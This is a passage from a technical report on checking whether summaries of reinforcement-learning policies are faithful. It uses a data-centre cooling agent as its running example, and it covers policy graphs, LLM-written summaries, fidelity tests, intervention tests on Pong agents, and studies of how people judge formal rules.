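| 3 | 8 | 27 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 59,049 |
| 20 | about 1 million | about 3.5 billion |
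| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ |

The Quine–McCluskey algorithm, a standard method for this kind of simplification, merges conditions pair by pair and then picks a smallest set that covers every case. The time and memory it needs grow exponentially with the number of predicates, so the cooling engineer cannot write a separate predicate for every rack and has to settle for a predicate like H.

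H has the same value whether one rack at the end of a row is hot or ten racks are. Suppose 26 records have the combination H ∧ C ∧ ¬R, and the agent lowers the cooling in the 6 where only rack 36 is hot and holds it in the other 20. No expression in H, C and R can separate the two groups, so the developer has to choose how the program treats mixed cases. For a safety check, it is better to include the combination in the program's answer. This overstates the problem, but the operators learn that the agent sometimes lowers the cooling with a hot rack, and they can investigate. If the program went by the majority instead, its answer would leave out the fault.

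A predicate such as "exactly one rack is hot" would separate the two groups, but only an engineer who already suspected this fault would have reason to write it. The method is therefore best at confirming or refuting behaviour that the experts have thought of.

### Graphs of abstract states

To check a rule about recovering within 10 minutes, the operators need to know what happens after an action, which a condition for that action does not show. In a policy graph, each node is a group of similar states, called an abstract state, and arrows show how the agent moves from one to another.

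Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced Abstracted Policy Graphs for deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. Their method takes a value function and a set of recorded transitions, which may come from training. It groups states into nodes using a measure of how important each feature is, then counts transitions to label the arrows between nodes with probabilities. If 200 transitions start in node A and 150 of these end in node B, the arrow from A to B has a probability of 0.75. Topin and Veloso prove that the worst-case running time grows with the square of the number of features and in proportion to the number of transitions. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that the size of the explanation grew linearly in Topin and Veloso's tests while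 the number of states grew exponentially. It also notes that claims that an earlier tree method is more readable are hard to assess without experiments on people.

The graph is a Markov chain, in which the next node depends only on the current one. This can badly distort a rule about time. For example, the cooling records might contain ten hot spells, nine lasting one step and one lasting eleven steps (55 minutes). The rack is still hot at the next step after 10 of the 20 hot steps, so the graph gives the arrow from "hot" back to "hot" a probability of 0.5. A reader who multiplies the probabilities would conclude that about one hot spell in a thousand lasts more than ten steps (0.5¹⁰), when in the records it is one in ten. The graph's probabilities are correct, but the "hot" node combines short and long spells. The operators should take the lengths of hot spells from the records and use the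 graph only to see which situations follow which.

CAPS, short for Comprehensible Abstract Policy Summaries, adds words to such graphs and also handles policies that choose actions at random. It first appeared in *CAPS* (2022), and *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions* (Liu, McCalmon and colleagues, 2023) describes an extended version. The user supplies predicates, and the program records fewer than 500 of the agent's steps. It then scatters artificial points evenly among the recorded states and trains a decision tree to distinguish the two. Regions dense with recorded states become clusters, and each cluster is a node of the graph. Cutting the tree higher up merges clusters and makes the graph smaller.

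The user can choose where to cut, or let the program pick the level that minimises

value error + average entropy + λ × number of clusters.

The value error measures how badly the graph's arrows predict the agent's expected return. Entropy measures how mixed the actions in a cluster are. It is 0 if the agent takes the same action in every state of the cluster, and 1 bit if it splits its choices equally between two actions. The size penalty, written λ in this report, determines how much accuracy the program gives up for a smaller graph.

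A formula like this is unlikely to give a rare exception its own node. In a cluster where the agent holds the cooling in 99 states and lowers it in one, the entropy is about 0.08 bits. If the graph has ten clusters and the agent takes only one action in each of the other nine, moving that one state into its own cluster reduces the average by about 0.008. Ignoring the value error, the program would add the cluster only if λ were smaller than that.

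The data may not contain the exception. At one step every five minutes, 500 steps cover less than 42 hours. If the agent meets a certain kind of state once in a thousand steps, a 500-step sample has a 61% chance of containing none. CAPS can combine steps from several runs, so a developer could start some runs with a hot rack.

Labelling the clusters removes more detail. Hayes and Shah's method, as Liu and colleagues apply it, describes a cluster using only predicates that are true in every one of its states. For one cluster from the pole-balancing task, no predicate was true in every state, so the method returned no description. CAPS includes a predicate if it is true in more than a chosen share of the states, and uses "or" to join predicates that cannot be true together. It described the same cluster as having an upright pole and a cart "either on the left or in the middle".

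The looser standard gives every node a useful label, but the label may be false for some of the states. With a threshold of 90%, a cluster of 100 states could be labeled "no rack is hot" even though five of them had a hot rack. If the action on the arrow is "lower", the node would appear to operators to comply with the rule, but it would contain five possible violations. The stricter standard would exclude this label. It would be safer to require predicates that appear in a domain rule to hold in all the states, and to keep the looser threshold for the rest.

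CAPS also marks the 10% of nodes where the policy most strongly favors one action, since the choice of action seems to matter there. For a deterministic policy, it measures this by the gap between the highest and lowest Q values. In the state with one hot rack, the gap was only 3, so CAPS would probably not mark the node, even though operators may consider the choice there essential.

Liu and colleagues tested the graphs on 163 paid online workers with the Mountain Car task, in which a weak car must rock back and forth in a valley to get up a hill. Each worker saw one picture of the car and had to find the matching node, then predict the next action. The workers learned which node was right before they made the prediction.

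| What the workers saw | Answers | Right node | Right action | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No graph | 33 | not asked | 3% | not asked |
| Abstracted Policy Graph | 39 | 3% | 28% | 3% |
| An older graph illustrated with pictures | 45 | 42% | 47% | 16% |
| CAPS graph | 46 | 78% | 87% | 70% |

Random guessing among three actions would be right 33% of the time, so people without a graph did far worse than chance. They probably assumed that a car that needs to go right should accelerate right, when the agent often does something else. The words clearly helped, although the paper's abstract reports a larger difference (80% against 10%) than its results table. The workers had to find one situation on a graph and read off an action. Checking a rule means going through every node to see whether any of them breaks it, which the study did not ask anyone to do.

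### Text written by a language model

A language model can turn records into ordinary prose without anyone having to write predicates or choose a number of nodes. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) presented a method for this. *From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026), published at AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents, extended the method to longer tasks.

In the first stage, a captioning program describes each recorded observation and action in fixed phrases, for example that the agent faces a locked door with a key on its left and moves forward. In most of the tests, the researchers recorded 50 runs per agent. They gave GPT-4 Turbo, an older language model, the captions, the rewards and a description of the task, and asked it for a concise summary of the policy. If the captions are too long for the model, it summarises them in parts and then summarises those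 summaries.

The model writes a different text each time, so the program generates several (ten in the 2025 version) and chooses one. It converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, averages the lists, and picks the text with the median distance from that average. Texts close to the average tend to be general and those far from it more specific, so the choice is a compromise. A detail that appears in only one draft may well be missing from the chosen text, whether the model invented it or it describes a real fault that the other drafts omit.

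The experts were six graduate students with experience in reinforcement learning, who watched two minutes of video of each agent and wrote their own summaries. The researchers split these summaries and the model's into single claims and compared them, giving half a point for a partial match. The 2026 paper reports an average recall of 0.840 (the share of the experts' claims that the model's summary contained) and an average precision of 0.839 (the share of the model's claims that the experts accepted). The earlier version, which covered fewer agents, reported a recall of 0.814 and a precision of 0.819.

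A precision of 0.839 means that about one point in six failed, counting partial matches as half a failure. One of the failures, rejected by every expert, was the claim that an agent often checks for walls in its path and in neighbouring squares. The experts' agreement doesn't prove a claim either, because they judged the claims from two minutes of video. If an agent breaks a rule once in several hours, the model could wrongly report that the agent always complies, and the experts could accept the claim.

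The wording of the summaries also makes them hard to check against a precise rule. One summary reads that an agent "consistently avoids lava, demonstrating awareness of environmental hazards." A domain rule would use the word "never", and it is unclear whether "consistently" allows one exception in a thousand steps. The second half describes the agent's awareness, which nobody can observe in a list of squares and moves. In the cooling example, "the agent responds promptly to hot racks" would fairly describe 54 of the 60 records, and the other 6 would not clearly make it false.

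In a user study, Admoni and colleagues compared the text with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which selects varied and important video clips of the agent. They recruited 200 people online and analysed the answers of 192. After watching two minutes of an agent at work, 75.5% said the text was the better summary. The participants then received either a text or clips and had to pick the matching agent from three short videos. They did this for three agents, and both groups did better than chance.

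None of the three differences between the groups was statistically significant, although the 2025 paper describes the text group's performance as equal or better. The odds ratios were 0.58, 0.76 and 1.39, where 1 means equal odds of a right answer, so the study does not rule out a moderate advantage for either group. For the short-sighted agent, people with the text were significantly more confident (p = 0.0008) but not significantly more accurate. Preference and confidence are therefore weak reasons to give operators text for a safety check.

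The comments suggest that this confidence came partly from the reasons the text gave. Several participants liked the text because it explained why the agent acted as it did, and one believed it had revealed the agent's strategies and code. But the language model received only the agent's observations, actions and rewards, and had no access to the policy's inner workings. Any reason in the text is therefore a guess that fits those records, and the text may be faithful only in the weaker sense.

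One way to restrain the language model is to give it a decision tree instead of raw records. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained a tree to imitate the agent. They then took the tests on the path that led to one decision and had the language model explain the decision from those tests. In a simulated rescue task, they examined 20 ambiguous states in which an exploring agent's next move would also have suited an agent with another strategy. Explanations based on the tree identified the strategy in 90% of these states, while explanations based on recorded states and actions identified it in none. They also found that explanations based on the tree contained fewer invented facts, and that people without expertise struggle to spot them.

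These explanations are local and can be no more faithful to the policy than the tree is. If the tree lacks a branch for rack 36, the model will write a fluent explanation of the wrong behaviour. Operators who have a text summary need someone to turn its claims into rules that a program can test against the policy.

### Size against detail

In all these methods, shortening the summary first removes whatever is rare or has little effect on the reward. A safety rule violation in a well-trained agent is likely to be both rare and of little effect on the reward. A larger summary is a poor remedy, since the 6 faulty records would still be scattered among thousands and the operators would have more to read.

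Making a separate summary for each rule, from the states the rule covers, is more promising. If the developer uses only the 60 records with a hot rack, the 6 faulty ones rise from 0.07% of the data to 10%, and a small tree with the number of hot racks as an input has a good chance of giving them a branch. The developer can also use a simulator to produce several thousand states with hot racks in every position. This works for rules that name the states they apply to, but it does not help with faults that no rule covers. Operators therefore still need a general summary, and they have to accept that it describes the agent's usual behavior and not the exceptions.

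| Summary | Size | Coverage | Does the vocabulary match the domain rules? | Do rare states survive? | Can it be executed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIPER tree | 3 to 9,757 nodes in the tests | Every state leads to an action | Only if the developer adds inputs such as the hottest rack's temperature | If a mistake there costs a lot of reward, or the tree is large | Yes, and it can replace the network |
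| Boolean decision rules | A few short conditions per action | Every state, but only through the chosen features | Yes, if the features match the rules | As disagreement with a rule, without their location | Yes, after a program computes the features |
| Autonomous Policy Explanation | One sentence per question, longer for irregular behaviour | The states the question is about | Yes, because the experts write the predicates | If a predicate separates them from ordinary states | Partly, by combining the answers for all actions |
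| CAPS graph | The user or the λ penalty decides | Clusters from fewer than 500 recorded steps | In the labels, though a label may be false for some states | Rarely, unless the developer samples them on purpose | Roughly, by taking the usual action in each cluster |
| SySLLM text | A short list of claims | Patterns the language model picks out, with no fixed boundary | Only loosely, through words such as "consistently" | Rarely, and invented behaviour may appear as well | No, unless someone first turns the claims into rules |

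## Testing whether the summary is faithful

Before anyone relies on a summary, the developer has to compare it with the policy. The least demanding tests need only a log of past states and actions. More demanding ones need the policy itself, so that the developer can run it on states they choose, and sometimes they also need a simulator.

### Fidelity on logged states

Let s₁ to s_N be the logged states, π(s) the agent's action in state s, and σ(s) the action the summary gives for it. Then

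fidelity = #{i : σ(sᵢ) = π(sᵢ)} / N,

where # means "the number of".

Suppose the data centre has a log of 10,000 decisions, about five weeks of operation. At least one rack is hot in 200 of these states, and the agent lowers the cooling in 20 of the 200. Summary A contains the line "when any rack is hot, never lower the cooling". It matches the agent's action in the other 180 hot states and in all 9,800 cool ones, so its fidelity is 99.8% overall and 90% in the hot states. An operator who reads the summary sees none of the 20 violations.

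Summary B is less accurate overall, but its branch for when rack 36 is the only hot rack matches 18 of the 20 violations. It wrongly shows the agent lowering the cooling in 4 other hot states, and it gives the wrong action in 150 cool states.

| | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity in all 10,000 states | 99.8% | 98.4% |
| Fidelity in the 200 hot states | 90% | 97% |
| Violations the summary reveals | 0 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
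| Violations it reports that did not happen | 0 | 4 |

A developer who chose by overall fidelity would give the operators Summary A. Fidelity should therefore be reported for the states the rule covers, together with the share of violations that the summary reveals:

violations revealed = (logged violations for which σ also gives the forbidden action) / (all logged violations).

Fidelity in the hot states is not enough without this share. If the agent had broken the rule only twice, Summary A would be 99% faithful in the hot states and still show neither violation.

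A program could find the 20 violations by searching the log, without any summary. The share is still useful because it indicates how well the summary shows rare behaviour in general, including faults that no written rule covers.

If the log contains no violations, the developer cannot calculate the share without planting a fault on purpose. A log with no violations is also limited evidence that the agent follows the rule. If hot states are independent, an agent that breaks the rule in 1.5% of them has about a 5% chance of getting through 200 without a violation (0.985²⁰⁰). But records taken five minutes apart are not independent, and 200 hot states might come from only 40 hot spells, so the uncertainty is larger.

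### Coverage and conflicts

A summary made of separate conditions may not apply to every state. Its coverage is

coverage = #{i : at least one condition matches sᵢ} / N.

Suppose a summary has conditions for all 9,800 cool states and none for the hot ones. Its coverage is 98%, and it may be right in every state it covers, but it leaves out the states the operators want to check. As with fidelity, the developer should report coverage separately for the states the rule applies to. A summary can also cover every state and still be wrong, as Summary A is.

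A conflict occurs when the summary lists the same condition for more than one action. If the only predicate about heat is "a rack is hot", the summary might include both "I hold the cooling when a rack is hot" and "I lower the cooling when a rack is hot". Both lines describe something the agent does, but a reader cannot tell which action to expect when a rack is hot.

Counting identical conditions misses some conflicts. The rules "hold when a rack is hot" and "lower when the outside air is cold" have different conditions, but both apply on a winter night with a hot rack. A better measure is the share of logged states that match conditions for two or more actions.

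Conflicts make a summary harder to read, so developers have a reason to remove them, but they can also indicate a fault. If a developer settled the conflict in the cooling log by majority and kept only "hold", the result would be Summary A. Developers should look at the records behind a conflict that involves a domain rule before removing it.

### Scoring a text explanation

A text explanation has no σ(s) until someone turns it into rules that a program can run. Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, automated this step at the telecoms company Ericsson and KTH, a technical university in Stockholm. They started from the method of Hayes and Shah, which finds the shortest logical expression for the states in which an agent takes an action. Their own version works as follows:

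1. A language model turns a question such as "When will you uptilt?" into a database query, which collects the logged states in which the agent took that action.
2. The program replaces each reading with a level, such as low, medium or high. An expert can set the thresholds, or a small decision tree for each reading can find values that separate the actions well.
3. A clustering algorithm groups similar states. In each group, the program keeps the most common combinations of levels until they make up a chosen share of the states, and discards the rest.
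4. Every reading that has the same level in all the remaining combinations becomes part of the group's condition. A template writes the conditions out as text, joined by "or".
5. To make rules, the program gives each condition c and action a a weight, the number of logged states that meet c and in which the agent took a, divided by the number that meet c. In a new state, it adds up the weights of the matching conditions for each action and takes the action with the highest total. If no condition matches, it uses the nearest one.

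The language model only interprets the question. Terra and colleagues also tried using three language models to write the text from the data, but the models left out some information and made mistakes in presenting the rest.

They tested the method on three open tasks, which were balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), landing a spacecraft (LunarLander) and driving a weak car out of a valley (MountainCar). The industrial case was a simulated mobile network with seven base stations, in which agents tilt the antennas up or down by one degree or leave them alone. Each log had about 10,000 steps. With two levels per reading, the averages over several settings were:

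| Task | Accuracy, Hayes and Shah's method | Accuracy, clustering | F1, Hayes and Shah's method | F1, clustering | States the clustering text does not cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | no explanation | 73.2% | no explanation | 72.3% | 1.7% |
| LunarLander | 42.8% | 41.4% | 35.1% | 28.9% | 17.2% |
| MountainCar | no explanation | 75.1% | no explanation | 54.0% | 1.5% |
| Antenna tilt | 72.0% | 72.6% | 60.2% | 52.4% | 3.1% |

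Accuracy here means how often an explanation matches the agent's logged actions. Hayes and Shah's method produced no explanation for two of the tasks because every combination of levels appeared under one or more actions, so there was no condition to report. Clustering always produced an explanation, but it was not very accurate. CartPole has only two actions, so choosing at random would score about 50%.

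Across all four tasks, going from two levels to six raised the average F1 from 59% to 75% and cut the average number of conflicts from 2.9 to 0.6, but the explanations grew from about 15 conditions to 21. In MountainCar, going from two levels to five raised accuracy only from 87.9% to 91.6%, while recall rose from 62.7% to 91.6%. The two-level rules had probably missed one of the less common actions, an error that has little effect on accuracy.

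Terra and colleagues then refined the thresholds in two ways. To reduce conflicts, the program takes the states that meet a conflicting condition, trains a small tree on them to find a threshold that separates the actions, and ends with the set of thresholds that leaves the fewest conflicts. To raise F1, it moves each threshold up and down in steps and keeps the best value. In MountainCar with five levels, the results were:

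| Refinement | Accuracy | F1 | Conflicts | Conditions | Uncovered states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.6% | 87.0% | 1.9 | 15.7 | 6.3% |
| Fewer conflicts | 92.8% | 87.7% | 0.9 | 15.6 | 3.6% |
| Higher F1 | 93.7% | 88.9% | 3.5 | 18.7 | 2.0% |

Either refinement can move a threshold away from its value in the domain rule. Terra and colleagues give the example of an expert who counts a signal quality above 13 dB as high, while the data separate better at 10 dB. If the threshold for "hot" in the cooling summary moved from 27 °C to 25.5 °C, the operators could no longer compare the summary's lines with their rule. The developer should keep the thresholds that appear in domain rules fixed and let the program adjust only the others.

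The discarding in step 3 is a bigger problem for a safety check, because the violations may be among the rare combinations it discards. When Terra and colleagues kept every combination of levels, the average F1 fell from 54% to 43%. They concluded that the rare combinations were most likely outliers, and settled on keeping 70%. If the cooling agent lowers the cooling in 2,000 of the 10,000 logged decisions, the 20 violations are 1% of those 2,000, and the program would probably discard them unless they formed a group of their own.

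The fidelity figures also somewhat overstate how faithful the explanations are. Terra and colleagues scored the rules on the same log they had generated them from. They counted uncovered states as correct when the nearest condition gave the right action, although a reader would find nothing about those states in the text. A fairer test would split the log by date, generate the summary from the earlier part and score it on the later part.

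### Putting the summary in control

A developer can test a summary that runs as a program by letting it do the agent's job in a simulator and measuring the result. Climent, Gnatyshak and Alvarez-Napagao did this for explanations of pole-balancing agents in *Applying and Verifying an Explainability Method Based on Policy Graphs in the Context of Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They built a graph of each agent's behaviour, using predicates in the style of Hayes and Shah. They then turned each graph into a controller that takes the action the agent took most often in the matching node.

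With ten predicates, the controller often let the pole fall or ran the cart off the track. The researchers suspected that the predicates could not describe a pole that leans but stays stable because the cart is moving. They added two predicates for this case, and the controller worked. A person reading the ten-predicate explanations would have had no obvious way to notice that the case was missing.

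The 105 trained agents succeeded in 78.65% of runs, and the controllers made from their summaries succeeded in 78.16%. Choosing at random between the agent and the controller at every step succeeded in 72.95% of runs, while mixing the agent's actions with random ones succeeded in 5.54%. However, the correlation between the agents' cart movements and the controllers' was 0.26. The controllers kept the pole up about as often as the agents did, but frequently by moving the cart differently. Climent and colleagues conclude that the explanations describe the general strategy but may not describe individual runs accurately.

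The antenna results of Terra and colleagues also show that higher reward can accompany lower fidelity. The highest possible reward per step is 1.

| What controls the antennas | Fidelity on the log | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| The trained agent | – | 0.554 |
| Hayes and Shah's method | 72.0% | 0.527 |
| Clustering, two levels, refined for fewer conflicts | 70.4% | 0.544 |
| Clustering, six levels, refined for higher F1 | 80.2% | 0.505 |
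| Clustering, six levels, unrefined | 78.9% | 0.497 |

The summary with the lowest fidelity earned the most reward of the four. In CartPole, by contrast, the two-level rules matched the agent in 73% of logged states but earned only about 17% of the highest reward in that task, because a few wrong actions at critical moments are enough to make the pole fall.

This test can be misleading for the cooling rule. Summary A never lowers the cooling while a rack is hot, so a simulated plant under its control would have no violations, even though the agent it describes breaks the rule in one hot state out of ten. Good performance shows only that the summary contains enough information to do the task.

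### States outside the log

The log contains only situations the plant has already been in, so a summary can be right about all of them and still be wrong about a new one, such as the first fan failure.

Climent et al. and Terra et al. both fill such gaps with the most similar state or condition they have. This can go wrong in the very states a safety rule covers. Suppose rack 36 is at 30 °C and the other 35 racks are at 24 °C. A recorded state with all 36 racks at 24 °C differs in one reading by 6 degrees, a distance of 6. A recorded state with ten racks at 30 °C, including rack 36, differs in nine readings by 6 degrees each, a distance of √(9 × 6²) = 18. The program would therefore choose the first recorded state and treat a state with an overheating rack as an ordinary cool one.

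A developer who can run the policy can create states that the log lacks, run the policy on each, and compare its action with the one the summary predicts. For the cooling rule, they might have the simulator produce 100 states for each of the 36 racks, with that rack as the only hot one. If the agent lowers the cooling whenever rack 36 alone is hot and never in the other cases, Summary A is wrong in 100 of the 3,600 states. Its fidelity is 97.2% over the whole set but 0% for rack 36, so the developer should calculate fidelity for each rack separately.

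It also helps to include the states the summary reaches when it is in control, as VIPER does when it trains a tree.

Fidelity outside the log depends heavily on which states the developer chooses. If most of the 3,600 states had ten hot racks, the same summary might score nearly 100%. So the figure does not estimate how often the summary will be wrong in daily use. The test is useful for finding states where the summary and the agent disagree. Even if a sample contains no disagreements, other states might, and ruling them out would take a proof that holds for all states.

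### Behaviour and what it depends on

None of the tests so far directly checks faithfulness in the stronger sense, which concerns what the agent's actions depend on. In *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents*, Admoni (2026) uses a definition of this kind for language models that explain their own decisions, comparing the features that drive a decision with those the explanation emphasises. In Admoni's tests, how well the two matched had little to do with the models' accuracy on their tasks.

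If a summary agreed with the policy for every possible combination of inputs, it would also respond to every change of input as the policy does, so it would be faithful in both senses. In practice the developer tests only a small part of the possible states, and two inputs may rise and fall together in all of them. A readable surrogate such as a decision tree does not establish which of the two affects the policy's output, since, as Zhang and colleagues note, a decision tree does not explicitly model causality.

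The video game Pong is a well-documented case. Each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball, and the score is the agent's points minus its opponent's, from −21 to 21. Agents learn to win easily, and anyone watching would assume they follow the ball.

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained a Pong agent that receives a list of objects and the relations between them instead of an image. They then used VIPER to turn its policy into a decision tree. The tree chose actions by the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This works because the game's built-in opponent constantly follows the ball. In a sample of 100,000 frames, the heights of the opponent's paddle and the ball had a correlation of 0.996.

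The researchers then hid the opponent, which kept playing. The agent's score fell to the level of random play, as did those of ordinary neural networks that learn from the image. Importance maps, which mark the parts of an image that influence an action, had not revealed the problem beforehand because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as they would for an agent that played for the right reasons.

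Two earlier papers had hinted at this. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) reported that when a strong Pong agent prepared a winning shot, its importance map showed little besides the agent's own paddle, not even the ball. *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) suggested that agents trained against an opponent that always tracks the ball use the opponent's paddle as an extra clue to where the ball is.

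Hiding the opponent is a crude test, because a screen with one paddle is unlike anything in training and could disturb a network for other reasons. A milder version leaves everything visible and freezes the opponent's paddle while the ball travels towards the agent. An agent that followed the ball would have no trouble with this. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, ran it on agents from six training methods:

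| Training method | Score in normal Pong | Score when the opponent freezes |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| MDQN | 20 | −16 |

Five of the six agents went from winning to losing heavily. IMPALA's score dropped only slightly, within the uncertainty of the scores. Agents that learned the same game therefore need not have the same dependence, so the developer has to test the particular agent that will run the plant. Blüml and colleagues also had people practise 15 games and then play a changed version of each. People's scores rose in 13 of them, including Pong, so the frozen opponent had not made the game harder.

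Suppose an operator's domain rule is "the agent moves towards the ball", and the summary reads "moves up when the ball is above its paddle, and down when it is below". If the agent actually follows the opponent's paddle, the summary would still match its behaviour almost all the time in ordinary games, because following either one leads to nearly the same moves. The operator would approve the agent, which would start losing as soon as it met an opponent that moved differently.

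### Changing one input at a time

The Pong experiments are intervention tests. The developer changes one input, leaves the others as they were and checks whether the action changes. If sᵢ′ is the state sᵢ with a new value for input j, then over n states

response to input j = #{i : π(sᵢ′) ≠ π(sᵢ)} / n.

Running the same changes through the summary shows whether it responds to the same inputs as the policy.

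In the earlier case of the night hours, the cooling agent responds to the clock while the tree that summarises it splits on rack temperature. Suppose the developer takes 500 logged night states in which the tree and the policy agree every time, so the tree's fidelity on them is 100%. The changes might give these results:

| Change to each of the 500 states | The policy's action changes in | The tree's action changes in |
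|---|---|---|
| The hour moves from 03:00 to 15:00 | 310 | 0 |
| Every rack becomes 4 °C hotter | 15 | 420 |

The tree is faithful to what the agent did on those nights but wrong about why.

If a policy always takes the same action in the same state, a developer can prove that it depends on an input by changing only that input and seeing the action change once. If the policy chooses at random, the developer has to compare the probabilities of its actions before and after the change.

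If changing an input doesn't change the agent's action, that proves much less. Suppose the agent lowers the cooling if it is night or if the load is low. On a night with low load, both are true, so changing either one alone makes no difference. The developer would have to change both together, and 40 inputs make 780 pairs. The agent may also respond to the racks as a group but hardly at all to any single rack, which is why the test above heats all 36 at once.

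Changing one input can also create a state that cannot occur. If the outside air is at 35 °C and every other reading is typical of January, the agent's response may be strange but irrelevant. The cooling engineer can name changes that could happen, such as a failed fan, a stuck sensor or a customer who works at night.

A developer who finds an unwanted dependence can remove the input and retrain the agent. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from their agent's list of objects, the agent scored 17.5 in normal Pong, against 17.2 before, and could also play with the opponent hidden. The cooling agent would be harder to repair this way. The outside temperature and the servers' load also differ between day and night, so an agent trained without the clock could still infer the approximate time from them. The developer would have to repeat the intervention tests on the new agent and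 change those readings as well.

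## How well people judge behaviour from written rules

Even if a summary of the cooling agent passes every test of faithfulness, an operator still has to read it and decide whether everything the agent might do is acceptable. Two experiments at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory studied this step on its own. Participants saw rules for an agent that could do anything the rules allowed and nothing else, so inaccurate rules could not explain any misjudgement.

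### Rules for a capture-the-flag game

In the first experiment, Siu and colleagues asked 62 adults whether a set of rules guaranteed that the blue team would win a game of capture the flag. Blue agents on a grid had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding stationary red agents. The participants were volunteers from the general public and members of research groups in formal methods, which includes temporal logic. They learned the game and the STL notation, answered practice questions with feedback, and then judged 30 cases drawn at random from a set of 60. The researchers paid each participant $5 plus $0.67 for each right answer, and gave $25 for the best score.

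Each case showed a map and a set of rules. The rules appeared as an STL formula, as indented English text with one statement per line, or as a decision tree. There were three possible answers:

- valid, because every run that follows the rules wins
- invalid, because no run can follow the rules
- invalid, because a run can follow the rules and still lose

Suppose the rules require a blue agent to reach the flag within 15 steps and return home within 30, but no rule covers a red agent standing in between. The rules allow both a path around the red agent, which wins, and a path straight into it, which loses, so the third answer is correct.

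On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 cases right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Picking one of the three answers at random would score 33%, but answering "valid" every time would score about 50%, because half of the 60 cases were valid.

Participants got no credit for correctly calling a rule set invalid if their reason was wrong, although an operator who did the same would have been right to refuse the agent. The share of correct decisions to approve or refuse was therefore probably somewhat higher than 45%.

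The format, length and nesting depth of the rules had no significant effect on accuracy. Participants tended to prefer the English text but were not measurably more accurate with it. Because that text contained no symbols, unfamiliar notation cannot fully explain the low scores. Some participants found the decision tree the easiest format, while others found it the hardest.

Scores also varied more than luck would explain, so some people were evidently much better at this than others. If everyone had a 45% chance of being right on every case, the standard deviation would have been about 9 points, √(0.45 × 0.55 / 30), instead of 20.

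### Approving bad rules

Participants gave more right answers than wrong ones when the rule set was valid (d = 0.82), but more wrong answers than right ones when it allowed a loss (d = −1.12). Here d is the difference divided by its standard deviation, and values beyond 0.8 in either direction count as large. Siu and colleagues call this tendency to approve rules regardless of their quality an affirmation bias. It is dangerous in a safety check because the operators would put a faulty agent in charge of the plant.

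They offer two explanations. People take longer to process negative information than positive information, and tend to avoid the extra effort. People may also be satisficing, or settling for the first answer that seems good enough. In this game, that would mean stopping after finding one winning run.

The researchers found signs of the same bias when they reanalysed data from Greenman and colleagues, whose participants had judged whether a single run satisfied a formula. Those participants were more accurate overall, but in one group, right answers did not significantly outnumber wrong ones when the run broke the formula.

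Software engineering provides independent evidence. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) tested 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professional developers. Each participant saw ten short functions, each with a description of its purpose and an assertion written by a language model. An assertion is a line of code stating a condition that the function's result must meet. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones.

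The size of the bias varied greatly from case to case. For a function that finds the elements two lists have in common, 92% of programmers recognised the correct assertion and 10% recognised the incorrect one. For a function about matching parentheses, 18% recognised the correct assertion and 82% the incorrect one. An operator who rejected a few faulty rule sets might therefore still approve the next faulty one.

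The response times are consistent with people stopping too early. Programmers who recognised an incorrect assertion as incorrect spent an average of 123 seconds on it, while those who accepted it spent 97 seconds. For correct assertions, the times hardly differed between right and wrong answers.

### Confidence and training

Siu and colleagues also asked participants to rate their familiarity with formal methods and their confidence in each answer. The researchers lowered the familiarity ratings of people who had misunderstood the question, for instance by counting everyday arithmetic as formal logic. After this adjustment, 13 participants had ratings of 4 or 5 out of 5. People with more familiarity tended to score higher, but the rank correlation was only 0.28. The 13 with high ratings were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong. The other 49 were slightly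 more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful (d = 0.12).

If operators behaved like these participants, their stated confidence would not help anyone decide which approvals needed a second look. A group larger than thirteen might have shown some difference. But Kaufman and Murali similarly found that programmers rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5 whether or not they were right, and that experience did not predict accuracy.

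One possible reason is that specialists in formal methods mostly write rules and use them in programs, and rarely search by hand for a harmful run that a rule allows. Siu and colleagues suggest that experience breaking rules may help more with this task than experience writing them.

### Constructing runs before answering

If people approve bad rules because they stop thinking too soon, making them work through what the rules allow might help. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested this in *STL: Still Tricky Logic* with 55 people and a simpler game. A blue agent had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one square of a stationary red player. Each participant judged whether ten rule sets, all shown as STL formulas, were "valid" or "invalid". The researchers did not offer an English version because earlier studies had found that readers of English rules fall back on everyday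 reasoning shortcuts.

A control group only judged the rules. A second group also had to construct runs that followed the rules. They needed three winning runs before they could answer "valid", or one losing run before they could answer "invalid". In a third group, a program checked each run and rejected it if it broke the rules. After three failed attempts in a row, participants in this group could give up and guess, but the guess counted as wrong.

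| Group | People scored | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 13 | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Constructing runs | 15 | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Constructing runs with feedback | 15 | 67% | 40 minutes |

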